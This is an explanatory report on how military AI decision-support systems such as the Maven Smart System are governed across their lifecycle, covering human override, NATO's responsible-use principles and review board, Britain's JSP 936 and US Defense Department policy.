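# Governing military AI decision-support systems from design to retirement

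## What military AI decision-support systems are and what a lifecycle is

A military AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to inform or recommend a military decision that a person formally makes. Armed forces use these systems to manage supply chains, forecast conflicts, run wargames and help choose what to attack. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals as typical inputs. The outputs are analyses, predictions and recommendations. Governing these systems means deciding what they may do, who checks them and when, from the first idea for a system until the last unit stops using it.

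Military decision-support software predates the current interest in AI. Earlier "expert systems" followed rules that specialists wrote by hand. Current systems rely on machine learning, which extracts statistical patterns from data, and increasingly on large language models. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide the functions of these systems into describing, predicting and recommending, and a single system may perform one or all of them. Sensor fusion is a form of description in which software combines a radar track, a drone video and an intercepted signal into one marker on a map. Systems that nominate targets go further and propose particular objects or people for attack, sometimes because data about them resemble data about known targets. Others propose courses of action, such as which aircraft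 to send.

Some of these functions leave people more room to catch mistakes than others. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, made this point at a summit session recorded in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023). He said that when software detects objects in satellite images, the findings go to people who can catch errors, but that there is much less of a human buffer when software selects actions.

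### Autonomous weapons and the human "loop"

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person may be watching and may be able to stop it, but the weapon can work without them. Decision-support software gives its output to a person who has to interpret it and act. Blanchard and Bruun describe this as the difference between executing a targeting decision and facilitating one. The difference affects how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier will attack the bus unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support tool endangers the bus only if a person accepts the tool's output and acts on it.

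Decision-support systems can also be used in more of the targeting process than autonomous weapons, which are used in the attack itself. Military doctrine describes targeting as a cycle: commanders set goals, staff identify targets and match weapons to them, units carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. Decision support can be used at every stage, although in mid-2025 Blanchard and Bruun still thought its use in setting the overall goals was more an aspiration than a reality.

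Engineers and officers describe a person's position in relation to a control loop. A person is "in" the loop if nothing happens until they act, "on" the loop if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene, and "out of" the loop if it acts and nobody is in a position to intervene. The person's position can change even when the machine stays the same. The American Patriot air-defence missile system, for example, has two modes that use the same hardware. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages without waiting for the operator. For this reason, Blanchard and Bruun argue that the boundary between weapon and decision support depends as much on configuration, rules of engagement and command as on the technology.

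Decision support keeps a person in the loop by definition, even if that person approves every recommendation within seconds. The ICRC warns of the user becoming a "human rubber stamp", a danger made worse by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Diplomats and campaigners often ask instead for meaningful human control, a contested term for human influence that is informed, timely and effective. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law who spoke at the session Woodcock recorded, objected that the term turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. The term also implies that the person judges independently of the machine, but in practice nobody can cleanly separate the person's influence from the machine's.

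Real-time override is a person's ability to reject, stop or reverse a system's output before it takes effect. An autonomous weapon might have a kill switch for this purpose. In decision support, override is usually a more ordinary action, such as dismissing an alert, asking for a second image, or calling off a strike before the aircraft arrives.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that came out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, calls it "an AI-based decision-support system". The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew the next year after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor.

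*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in 2026, gives the fullest public description of the system. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including drone and satellite feeds. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts confirm or correct the labels. A user can then select a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. Language models answer questions in ordinary English and help to develop courses of action. The user orders the strike and watches its effects in the same interface. In the Army version that Probasco studied, a strike request goes up the chain of command for approval, so a commander formally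 makes the decision.

Maven has had a large effect on pace and staffing. Probasco reports that a targeting team of roughly 20 people, using Maven in exercises, matched the efficiency of a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff behind it. This is little evidence of how often either team was right. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. The figure covers targets that Maven helped to strike in any way, so it does not measure how many an algorithm found. The number of users doubled from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. In March, the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a formally approved acquisition programme with a place in the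 budget. NATO has also bought a version.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software picked out a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore an arm off a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and has not released the results of a second review. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the image was not enough to determine whether attacking it was lawful. Neil Davison of the ICRC had made a more general version of this point at the 2023 session, saying that software that recognises the shape of a tank has made no legal judgement about attacking it. At most, it supplies a technical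 proxy for one part of that judgement.

### A notional vehicle-flagging tool

Maven is too large and too secret to follow through every stage of its life, so the example here is a smaller, hypothetical tool. An army brigade uses it to scan drone and satellite imagery and flag vehicles as possible military targets. Each flag consists of a cropped image, a location, a suggested vehicle type and a confidence score. An analyst accepts the flag, rejects it or asks for another look. Accepted flags go to a targeting cell, where a commander with a legal adviser decides whether to attack. The tool is not connected to any weapon, and it does not identify people or recommend munitions. It handles each image separately, unlike an agentic system, which pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own sources and tools.

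This is a mild case, at the end of the range where Pavlin saw the most room for human correction. The analyst can override the tool in real time by rejecting a flag. Even here, the override doesn't cover vehicles the tool misses, because no flag appears for the analyst to reject.

### The engineer's lifecycle

Rather than rely on the analyst alone, an armed force can use lifecycle controls, which are the limits, tests, approvals, training and monitoring it applies before, around and after a system's use. Whether these controls can make up for a weak or missing override is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what "lifecycle" covers.

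For engineers, a lifecycle is a sequence of stages. *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025) reduces the nine stages of an earlier engineering framework to four: plan, design, develop and deploy. In planning, the army fixes the scope of the vehicle-flagging tool and the analyst's role. Design turns these into requirements, such as which vehicle types the tool must recognise and what the analyst sees on the screen. Development means building and testing the tool, and deployment includes both operation and maintenance. Every stage also involves checking legal and policy requirements, preparing the people involved, and assessing risks. Longer versions of the sequence add decommissioning at the end.

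Most of the field's technical terms belong to a particular stage of the lifecycle. Legal review, a state's check that it can lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare, should start early. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the work of finding out whether a system meets its specification (verification) and suits its use (validation). The vehicle tool could pass verification but fail validation if it met every written requirement on clear summer images and the brigade then fought under winter cloud. An assurance case is a structured argument that links each claim about the system to the evidence for it. For example, trial results, training records and a list of known failures might support a claim that the tool is fit for open farmland in daylight. The tool's operating limits are the tasks, places, conditions and users for which the army has tested and approved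 it.

Fielding is the authorised release of the system to units. After that, performance may change because the world, the data or the system has changed. Engineers call this drift. A re-test trigger is a change or event defined in advance, such as a new camera on the drones or a move to another climate, after which the operator must test the system again.

Real development is less orderly than the list. Maven's developers worked with the Army in 90-day rounds of building, testing, feedback and release. Probasco recounts that soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather shifted and went back to the developers to improve it. A sequence of stages can include such loops from use back to development, but they fit poorly with the idea that a system is finished once it passes a review.

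### The lawyer's and social scientist's lifecycle

*Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, a June 2026 paper by Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues, argues that the lifecycle concept has a deeper problem than untidy stages. The four scholars, who come from law, engineering, political theory and international relations, call the lifecycle a "travelling concept", a term that picks up different assumptions as it moves between disciplines. Engineers mean a progression of stages, while lawyers and social scientists often mean a continuing interaction among technology, institutions, professional habits, legal duties and political incentives. On the second, socio-technical reading, responsibility arises from how engineers, commanders, procurement officials, legal advisers and others deal with one another over the life of the system, rather than at any one stage.

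A regulator who takes the engineering view sets conditions that a system must meet before it moves to the next stage. The rules list the tests, documents and approvals required at each stage, and an inspector can check whether they exist. A regulator who takes the socio-technical view starts earlier, by asking whether the army should have the system at all and which judgements must stay with people. Under this view, operators and lawyers join the planning, engineers stay involved after fielding, units report incidents, and someone studies how the tool is changing the way its users decide.

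Suppose the vehicle-flagging tool works well, so the brigade halves its team of analysts. The code, cameras and terrain haven't changed, so re-test triggers based only on technical changes would not fire. Yet each remaining analyst now has half the time for each flag, which weakens the human override that the planners counted on. In a real case of change from outside engineering, a political dispute put a central component of Maven up for replacement. CSIS reports that a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to require its suppliers to remove Claude, Anthropic's language model, which had powered Maven's language functions. Anthropic challenged the order in court.

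The two readings are closer than they may seem. Assaad, an engineer, is an author of both the four-stage model and the critique, and the model already includes training people and testing them together with machines. Dorsey and colleagues say that engineering has its own governance for the whole life of a system, but they warn that a framework that lists stages without real oversight can become a checklist that looks responsible and restrains nobody. A weakness of the socio-technical reading is that responsibility spread across many relationships may be hard to assign to anyone. To address this, Dorsey and colleagues propose documenting intended uses, assumptions, known limits, human reviews and lessons from operations, starting at the planning stage, so that an investigator can trace a bad outcome back to a decision. The proposal is sensible and has a precedent in aviation, but they offer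 no military case in which it has worked. It is probably most practical to keep the engineer's stages, because they give an inspector something to inspect, and to reopen them when staffing, workload or purpose changes.

### Why decision support is hard to place under rules

Unlike weapons, which are a recognisable kind of object, decision support is spread over so many uses that a regulator must first choose whether to regulate the platform, a function within it, or a particular use. The Pentagon's Maven platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The same platform may both nominate targets and order spare parts, and rules strict enough for the first task would be far too strict for the second.

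Decision-support systems are also hard to regulate because a person formally makes the decision, so every such system satisfies a rule requiring a human decision from the day it arrives. The law of armed conflict already binds the commander, and the ICRC agrees that people, not the system, must comply with it. The case for special rules is that the software shapes what the commander sees before any deciding starts. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a tool that ranks targets influences which ones get attention at all. For autonomous weapons, states can write limits on target types, area and duration. Rules for decision support have to secure something less tangible, which is users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard the output. That ability varies with circumstances that no inspection of the software would reveal. In Klonowska's example, a user with one hour to decide deals with the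 system quite differently from a user with five.

The legal category of decision-support systems is also unsettled. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. This clearly covers autonomous weapons. The ICRC holds that it also covers decision-support systems that affect how forces use weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun found that states had not systematically addressed the question.

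A group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2016, but decision support had no dedicated diplomatic forum in mid-2025. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine have since drawn policymakers' attention to it, and the UN General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026. Adding decision support to the weapons talks might save effort, but Blanchard and Bruun see a dilemma in it. Diplomats could discuss only the few systems that most resemble weapons and leave out the rest, or they could try to cover the whole range and risk a discussion too shallow to be useful.

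## NATO's principles of responsible use and how they are applied

In October 2021, NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy, which contains six Principles of Responsible Use for AI in defence. According to NATO's published summary, the principles apply to all types of AI application, so they cover decision-support systems whether or not these count as weapons. NATO and its member states promise to follow the principles at the various stages of an application's lifecycle, both for systems they develop and for those they consider deploying. The principles create no new law, and NATO calls them a baseline that rests on existing legal and ethical commitments and leaves national obligations in force.

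### The six principles as questions

The table sets each principle beside a question that the project owner, the official responsible for the vehicle-flagging tool, would have to answer.

| Principle | What NATO commits to | Question about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Following national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply | Can the brigade rely on the flags and still meet its duty to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones? |
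| Responsibility and accountability | Appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility | Who answers for a wrongly accepted flag: the analyst, the commander or the officer who approved the tool? |
| Explainability and traceability | Applications that people can appropriately understand and review | Can an investigator find the image, the software version and the analyst behind a given flag? |
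| Reliability | Explicit, well-defined use cases, with testing inside them across the whole life cycle | For which terrain, weather, cameras and vehicle types does test evidence exist? |
| Governability | Use for the intended function, appropriate human-machine interaction, and the ability to detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate the system | Who would notice that the tool had begun to misbehave, and who could switch it off? |
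| Bias mitigation | Proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data sets | Did the training images include enough buses, tractors and other local civilian traffic? |

Of NATO's principles, reliability gives an inspector the most to check. If an army has declared and tested a system only for use on open farmland in daylight, it has no evidence that the system is reliable in a town and cannot claim to follow the principle when using it there.

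The 2021 strategy mentions bias against personal traits such as gender and ethnicity, which matters little for a tool that analyses images of vehicles, but other kinds of bias can also affect such a tool. Street and Bjelogrlic (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, point to survivor bias, in which data come only from equipment that did not fail critically. The brigade's training images could have this flaw if drones sent over well-defended positions never came back. The images would then include few of the vehicles that the brigade most wants to find.

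Three of the principles depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", which NATO does not define. *Policy Implications of the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization Framework* (2025), from the Hague think tank HCSS, treats the principles as a general framework whose practical meaning varies with the setting. That is reasonable for a text that has to cover uses as different as submarines and payroll, but somebody then has to decide what the word requires for each system.

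### Does governability include a right to override?

Governability is the principle closest to real-time override. It requires applications to allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. People must also be able to take steps, "such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when a system shows unintended behaviour.

Deactivation stops a system, whereas override rejects a single output. Suppose the vehicle-flagging tool produces 200 flags a day and the army's requirement allows one in ten to be wrong. On a day with 20 false flags, the tool is working as intended and nobody has grounds to deactivate it, but the safety of the people in those 20 vehicles depends on someone rejecting each flag. On a day with 80 false flags, there would be good grounds to deactivate the tool. Doing so would prevent further errors, but it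 would not recall the flags that analysts had already passed to the targeting cell. The principle also does not specify how quickly a person must be able to act, or who that person is.

The phrase "appropriate human-machine interaction" could be read to require that analysts be able to reject the targets a tool nominates, since it is hard to see how the interaction could be appropriate otherwise. An analyst with only a few seconds to review each flag might also cite the phrase to argue for more time. She would have no right to it, however, because the principles are commitments between governments and provide no body to which she could appeal.

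Street and Bjelogrlic, who develop AI at a NATO agency but wrote in a personal capacity, interpret governability differently, as careful management, monitoring and the ability to roll a system back. These are lifecycle controls. Rolling back usually means returning to an earlier version, which helps with the flags the system raises afterwards.

The wording may be loose because it has to cover many kinds of system. NATO's Autonomy Implementation Plan, which ministers endorsed in 2022, applied the same six principles to AI-enabled autonomous systems, and "deactivation" suits a drone better than a list of recommendations. The principles do not mention meaningful human control, although NATO's research groups have studied human control of AI for years. Governability therefore allows real-time override but does not guarantee it.

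### The review board and self-assessment

In the 2021 strategy, NATO also promised to carry out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI. On 13 October 2022, NATO announced that defence ministers had agreed to set up the Data and AI Review Board to govern the responsible use of AI and data across NATO's own organisation. Each member state nominates one representative, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The representatives include lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethicists.

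In the founding text, NATO requires people who lead AI projects in the "NATO Enterprise", meaning the alliance's headquarters, commands and agencies, to "periodically complete self-assessments" of how well they follow the principles. Member states may use the board's toolkits if they wish. The self-assessment requirement would therefore not apply to the vehicle-flagging tool while a national army owned it. If a NATO headquarters bought it, the project owner there would have to complete the assessment.

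The founding text does not specify how often "periodically" means or what happens after a poor result. It gives the board no power to inspect a system or halt a project.

Street and Bjelogrlic describe in detail how a development team could assess its own work. The team begins by asking what happens when the AI is wrong. It considers nine kinds of risk, including operational, legal, physical and financial risk, and places the application in a risk tier. It then works through a checklist that covers the data, the model, explainability, fairness, integration with other systems, working practices and the audit trail. The tier determines whether each check is required, recommended or unnecessary.

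The vehicle-flagging tool would belong in a high tier, because a false flag could contribute to an attack on civilians. Its developers would probably have to measure performance separately on parts of the data, such as images with snow, instead of relying on one average. They might also have to show what caused a flag. Street and Bjelogrlic suggest saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result. A map might show that the tool had responded to a vehicle's shadow. However, such explanations only approximate how a complex model works, and the most accurate models are often the hardest to interpret.

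This method's weakness is that the development team decides which steps its own product needs. The team can skip a required check that does not apply or is not feasible, if it records why. A reviewer may be a colleague from the same team, although higher-risk applications are more likely to get an independent reviewer. Street and Bjelogrlic seem aware of the problem, since they list tests that allow independent validation among the key attributes of responsible AI. They also warn that their process cannot guarantee that a team will find every fault.

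### The certification standard

The board's first task was to write a certification standard for responsible AI, which could have given all these self-assessments a common measure. It was to be a process standard, under which an assessor would check how a team had built and managed its system, for instance whether it had documented its training data. A certificate would therefore not guarantee a level of performance, such as finding 95 per cent of tanks. When the board started work on 7 February 2023, NATO (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline and promised "concrete checks and balances", notably on governability, traceability and reliability.

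NATO's public pages do not show that it issued the standard. In May 2024, five months after the deadline, a NATO adviser gave a public presentation on the board's work, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024). It described the task as turning the principles into "standards, assessments, toolkits and best practices" and listed no finished standard. Two months later, NATO's revised AI strategy still referred to developing a "baseline recommendation" on testing and certification.

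NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, the latest evidence, was updated on 30 November 2026. Its timeline records the start of work on the standard but not its completion, although it includes events as minor as the opening of a web portal. The page still describes the board as the focal point for governing responsible AI, so the board has continued past its first deadline. A slide in Gustave (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*, lists a "Certification Standards Framework" beside the board. Gustave, the chief data officer at NATO's military headquarters, may have meant a finished document or a plan for one. NATO could have an internal version, but nearly three years after the deadline, outsiders cannot read the standard or learn which systems comply with it.

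### From certification to faster adoption

No single document replaced the standard. The revised strategy, which NATO leaders endorsed in July 2024, kept the six principles and promised a growing range of standards, assessment templates and review processes. NATO also planned an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It would use the test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's defence technology accelerator, which had expanded its network to 182 centres in March 2024. Under the strategy, allied testing facilities should be able to determine whether an application is safe to use and follows the principles.

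If NATO carried out this plan, it would improve on certifying processes alone. A test centre could try the vehicle-flagging tool under winter cloud, which a review of paperwork cannot do. But the public has seen little of the plan. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that NATO had not released the full strategy and that the official summary included few details. The clearest sign of activity since then is a testing campaign that began in March 2026 at a NATO range in Latvia. That range is for uncrewed systems, so the campaign is of limited help in judging software that advises a headquarters.

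The revised strategy also shows a growing concern with speed. NATO considered it "vital" to use generative AI, where applicable, as soon as possible. In June 2025, allied leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which sets a maximum of 24 months for adopting new technological products and integrating them into the armed forces. The plan offers members shared objectives and best practices to help them commit resources and "accept risk". It also includes testing and new NATO "standards of approval", which it presents as ways to build trust and make investment less risky.

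### NATO buys Maven

The Maven Smart System is a good test of these arrangements because NATO bought it for its own headquarters, where the self-assessment duty applies. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), where Street and Bjelogrlic worked, made the purchase. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) dates the deal to 25 March 2025 and lists targeting, intelligence fusion and planning among the system's functions. The purchase was completed six months after the requirement was outlined, and NCIA expected the system to be first used within 30 days of the announcement.

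NATO did not hold a competition. A representative of SHAPE, the alliance's military headquarters in Belgium, told Janes (2025) that Maven was already "active and proven" across nine NATO nations. That experience is weak evidence about a new configuration with different data and users. In RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), an analyst at the London defence institute called the six-month timeline "insane by defence standards". He explained that buying, certifying and deploying software typically takes years, and that the software is usually out of date by then.

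A small team called Task Force Maven introduced the Maven Smart System at SHAPE. NATO used it in several exercises, and on 22 June 2026 it reached "full technical operational capability". The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that it met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, the command that SHAPE leads. The centre's commander said his staff had tested automated scripting and the responses of the opposing force in that year's STEADFAST DETERRENCE exercise. These functions help to run an exercise, and the announcement gives no results for targeting.

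Separately, NATO's Security Accreditation Board cleared Maven for the alliance's classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the task force's director, took this as "full authorization to operate NATO MSS for everything", including missions. But security accreditation tests whether a system can safely handle classified information, so a system could pass and still rank targets badly.

Accreditation may also reduce later scrutiny. In Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed*, David said that full accreditation would let his team change the software for new integrations without clearing the same hurdles again. According to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), the team had connected 15 systems to Maven in under a year, and users were building their own applications on it, nearly 50 so far. David expected hundreds of builders by the end of the year.

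An officer could build something like the vehicle-flagging tool on this platform. Under the reliability principle, the new application would need its own defined use and its own tests, no matter how secure the platform is. David did not describe such a check.

The task force has described other safeguards. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, its head of AI, gave the best example in AFCEA's *NATO's ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. If a member state marks an image "not for targeting", a tag in the file keeps it out of Maven's targeting workflows, so users don't have to remember the restriction. NATO also controls software updates and holds the data on its own servers. David told Defence iQ that the team was building a record of where each piece of information came from and which application changed it. This record would directly address the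 traceability principle by letting an analyst trace a flag back to a particular drone image, but it would not show whether the vehicle in the image was a tank.

The two officers described human control differently. David said that AI does not make the decision and that a human stays in the loop for lethal engagement. Lubecke, discussing a future of autonomous warfare rather than Maven's current procedures, said that machines must communicate directly with each other and "the human can only get involved when they have to". People would keep "some agency" to change the outcome of a fight that was going badly. But a commander with that power may still have no chance to reject an individual bad target.

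NATO's announcements of the purchase and of the June milestone do not mention the six principles or the review board. They include no error rates, operating limits or results from the promised risk or impact assessment. The staff know the policy, since Gustave presented the principles and the board in the same talk as Maven. Some of the missing evidence may exist but be classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone made the assessment.

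Use of Maven has grown in the meantime. By mid-2026 the system had more than 10,000 users. At the end of November, Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported that it was available to everyone in Allied Command Operations and that NATO expected to extend it to the whole enterprise. A NATO vice admiral has told Janes that "we are at the foothills of understanding" what Maven could do, and urged care over the data going into and out of it.

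### Speed and national responsibility

Self-assessment leaves the judgement to people whose project depends on a favourable answer. With no published standard and no power of enforcement, the reliability of that judgement depends almost entirely on the professionalism of the staff. NATO defends its approach partly by citing the need for speed. Under its founding text, the board must ensure that its work does not "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". David said more bluntly in his Defence iQ interview that NATO and Europe "tend to over-engineer policies and over-regulate" their access to technology.

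The board's instruction forbids only unnecessary barriers. Independently measuring how often Maven mislabels vehicles would take some time, and delay can do harm, as the RUSI analyst's remark about outdated software shows. But that measurement is hard to call unnecessary for a system that NATO uses in targeting. Publishing a summary of a finished assessment would cause hardly any delay.

NATO also replies that its members govern their own forces. All 32 are responsible for their own AI policies and regulations, as Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI* notes, and some, including Britain and the United States, have their own rules. This explains why the board can only advise a national army, but not the silence about Maven, which NATO owns and runs itself.

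National freedom also causes a practical problem. A NATO official named Lynch told Developments Today that two allies' systems could send conflicting intelligence reports to the same commander, who would have to decide which one to trust. If two armies had tested their vehicle-flagging tools in different ways, a confidence score of 0.9 might mean different things in the two reports. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* proposes that the review board could coordinate shared data sets for decision support. These could include a common set of test images, which would at least make the scores comparable.

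Voluntary principles work best when members have similar aims, and NATO members' aims have diverged since 2021. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, argues that the second Trump administration has abandoned many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy as it competes with China. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapon systems they bought from the United States would keep complying with the shared principles. Some are now looking for alternatives. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for Palantir's products to be replaced within two years, and the French army has tested its own command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise. A European supplier would make the alliance less dependent on the United States, but NATO would still need to test the new system and decide how much of the evidence to publish.

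## National rules and international commitments

NATO leaves its members to govern their own forces, so the project owner of a national vehicle-flagging tool has to look for binding rules in their own country. A statute binds a defence ministry until the legislature changes it. Ministry policy binds the ministry's staff, but whoever issued it can usually amend or waive it. A political declaration imposes no duty on a project office until the government that endorsed it puts the commitment into a statute or an order. The law of armed conflict applies throughout, but it does not specify how to test software.

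### Britain's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets out detailed public rules that explicitly cover decision support. As a Joint Service Publication, it is policy for the whole ministry, including the armed forces, but it is not an Act of Parliament. It applies to suppliers only through their contracts with the ministry. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version was due by November 2026.

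The rules apply to software that recognises objects in surveillance imagery, as the vehicle-flagging tool does, and to tools that develop courses of action, allocate tasks or plan logistics. They exclude public search engines and low-risk office software. Staff must follow them from before a tool's first concept until its disposal.

In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as possible. A project that cannot meet a compulsory requirement may "tailor" it, provided staff assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note describes the document as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development.

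Five ethical principles underlie the rules. Human-centricity means assessing the benefits and harms to everyone the system affects, and the ministry's examples include the targets of military action. Responsibility means establishing who is accountable for outcomes and how people exercise control. The other three (understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability) have close counterparts among NATO's principles. On understanding, the ministry concedes that nobody may be able to explain why a machine-learning system produced a particular output. It argues that performance matters more, so it emphasizes testing. An investigator might therefore learn that the vehicle-flagging tool mistakes one tractor in 30 for a military truck, but not why it flagged the one that a commander attacked.

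### Who approves a British system

Under JSP 936, the operator shares responsibility for how a system behaves. Each major organisation within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who must ensure that all its AI projects have appropriate ethical assurance. The organisation's executive board must send a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants. When a system passes from its developers to the organisation that will use it, that organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the risk. JSP 936 recommends an independent ethics check but does not require one, even for projects with significant ethical risk.

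The level of risk determines how high a project must go for approval. Staff rate the likelihood and impact of harm together.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that runs the project, which may delegate the decision |

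The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains when all controls are in place and work as intended. A decision-support project can therefore count the human reviewer as a control and, as a result, seek approval at a lower level. Suppose the vehicle-flagging tool raises its usual 20 false flags a day. Staff assume the analyst will reject 18 of them and two will reach the targeting cell, so they rate the residual risk as moderate and the Army itself approves the tool. If a tired analyst rejects only ten, the other ten reach the cell, five times as many as staff assumed. The ministry requires evidence for decisions about risk and user involvement in testing, so a careful project would measure the analyst's performance first, but the ministry doesn't specify how good that evidence has to be.

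The same problem can arise after approval, for instance if the brigade halves its team of analysts. Staff must repeat the risk assessment after "material changes to scope or outputs", and the cut arguably changes neither. But they must also re-examine how people exercise control whenever the context of use changes, and a RAISO could reasonably treat the cut as such a change.

### British requirements at each stage

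The ministry sets requirements for the lifecycle stages that most projects share, but it does not prescribe one lifecycle for every project. It calls the conditions in which a system has to work the "operational design domain", which corresponds closely to operating limits.

| Stage | What staff must do | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Seek legal advice, assess ethical risk and plan how to meet the five principles | Keep agreed plans under version control |
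| Requirements | Analyse the hazards that AI introduces, and define the operating limits and performance targets | State how tests will demonstrate each requirement |
| Data and model | Keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification, and record known errors and weaknesses | Collect the verification data separately where possible |
| Testing | Test across the operating limits, including their edges, and demonstrate safe behaviour outside them | Provide evidence that the testing was sufficient |
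| Use | Monitor the surroundings and the system's performance | Have an expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions |
| Updating | Test old behaviour as well as new, and involve users | Secure continued access to data and algorithms in the contract |
| Withdrawal | Take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until a review at the appropriate level | Plan for obsolete hardware, software and data |

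These requirements would catch some serious mistakes. If the brigade moved from dry farmland into snow, monitoring of the surroundings should show that the tool was outside its operating limits. If a supplier retrained the tool to recognise a new type of armoured vehicle, staff would have to check that it could still recognise the old ones, because retraining can cause a model to lose existing abilities, which is known as "catastrophic forgetting".

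JSP 936 does not specify error rates or monitoring intervals, however. Staff must monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", which one project might read as hourly and another as monthly. A single number would make little sense for both personnel software and weapons, so each project has to set its own. The ministry suggests, as one possible benchmark, that a new system should perform at least as well overall as whatever it replaces. If the brigade's analysts used to mislabel 12 vehicles in 100 and the tool mislabels 10, the tool meets that benchmark even if it mislabels 30 in 100 in towns. The required testing across all the operating limits should reveal that weakness, but only if staff report the results for towns separately.

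The two provisions that would most help the analyst override the system are only recommendations. The first is that experts check outputs that support risky decisions. The second is that staff identify alternative sources of information when AI gives "advice" to an operator. A second, independent image of the vehicle would give the analyst a reason to reject a flag that looked convincing.

The ministry grounds its policy in meaningful human control, which people exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement". Every project must set out who is accountable and where that involvement takes place, which need not be at the moment of use. The ministry notes that controls to keep a system lawful may apply at any point in its development and use. A project could therefore argue that tight operating limits and good tests amount to human control even if analysts rarely reject a flag. British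 policy does not rule out that argument, and the RAISO and the approving official have to judge it.

### American principles and the weapons directive

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply to decision support as well as weapons. NATO's later principles define "governable" in much the same way.

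The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022 gave Pentagon offices tasks for applying the principles throughout acquisition and use. Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that the strategy rejected the idea of ethics as a "final check-in-the-box before fielding". Courtney also cites a 2023 finding by Congress's auditors that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. Project offices therefore had principles to follow but little common instruction on what to ask of a supplier.

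Directive 3000.09 is more specific, but it covers weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive is meant to prevent unintended engagements, in which a weapon attacks something its operators did not intend. It doesn't cover stand-alone decision-support software, because that software doesn't carry out attacks.

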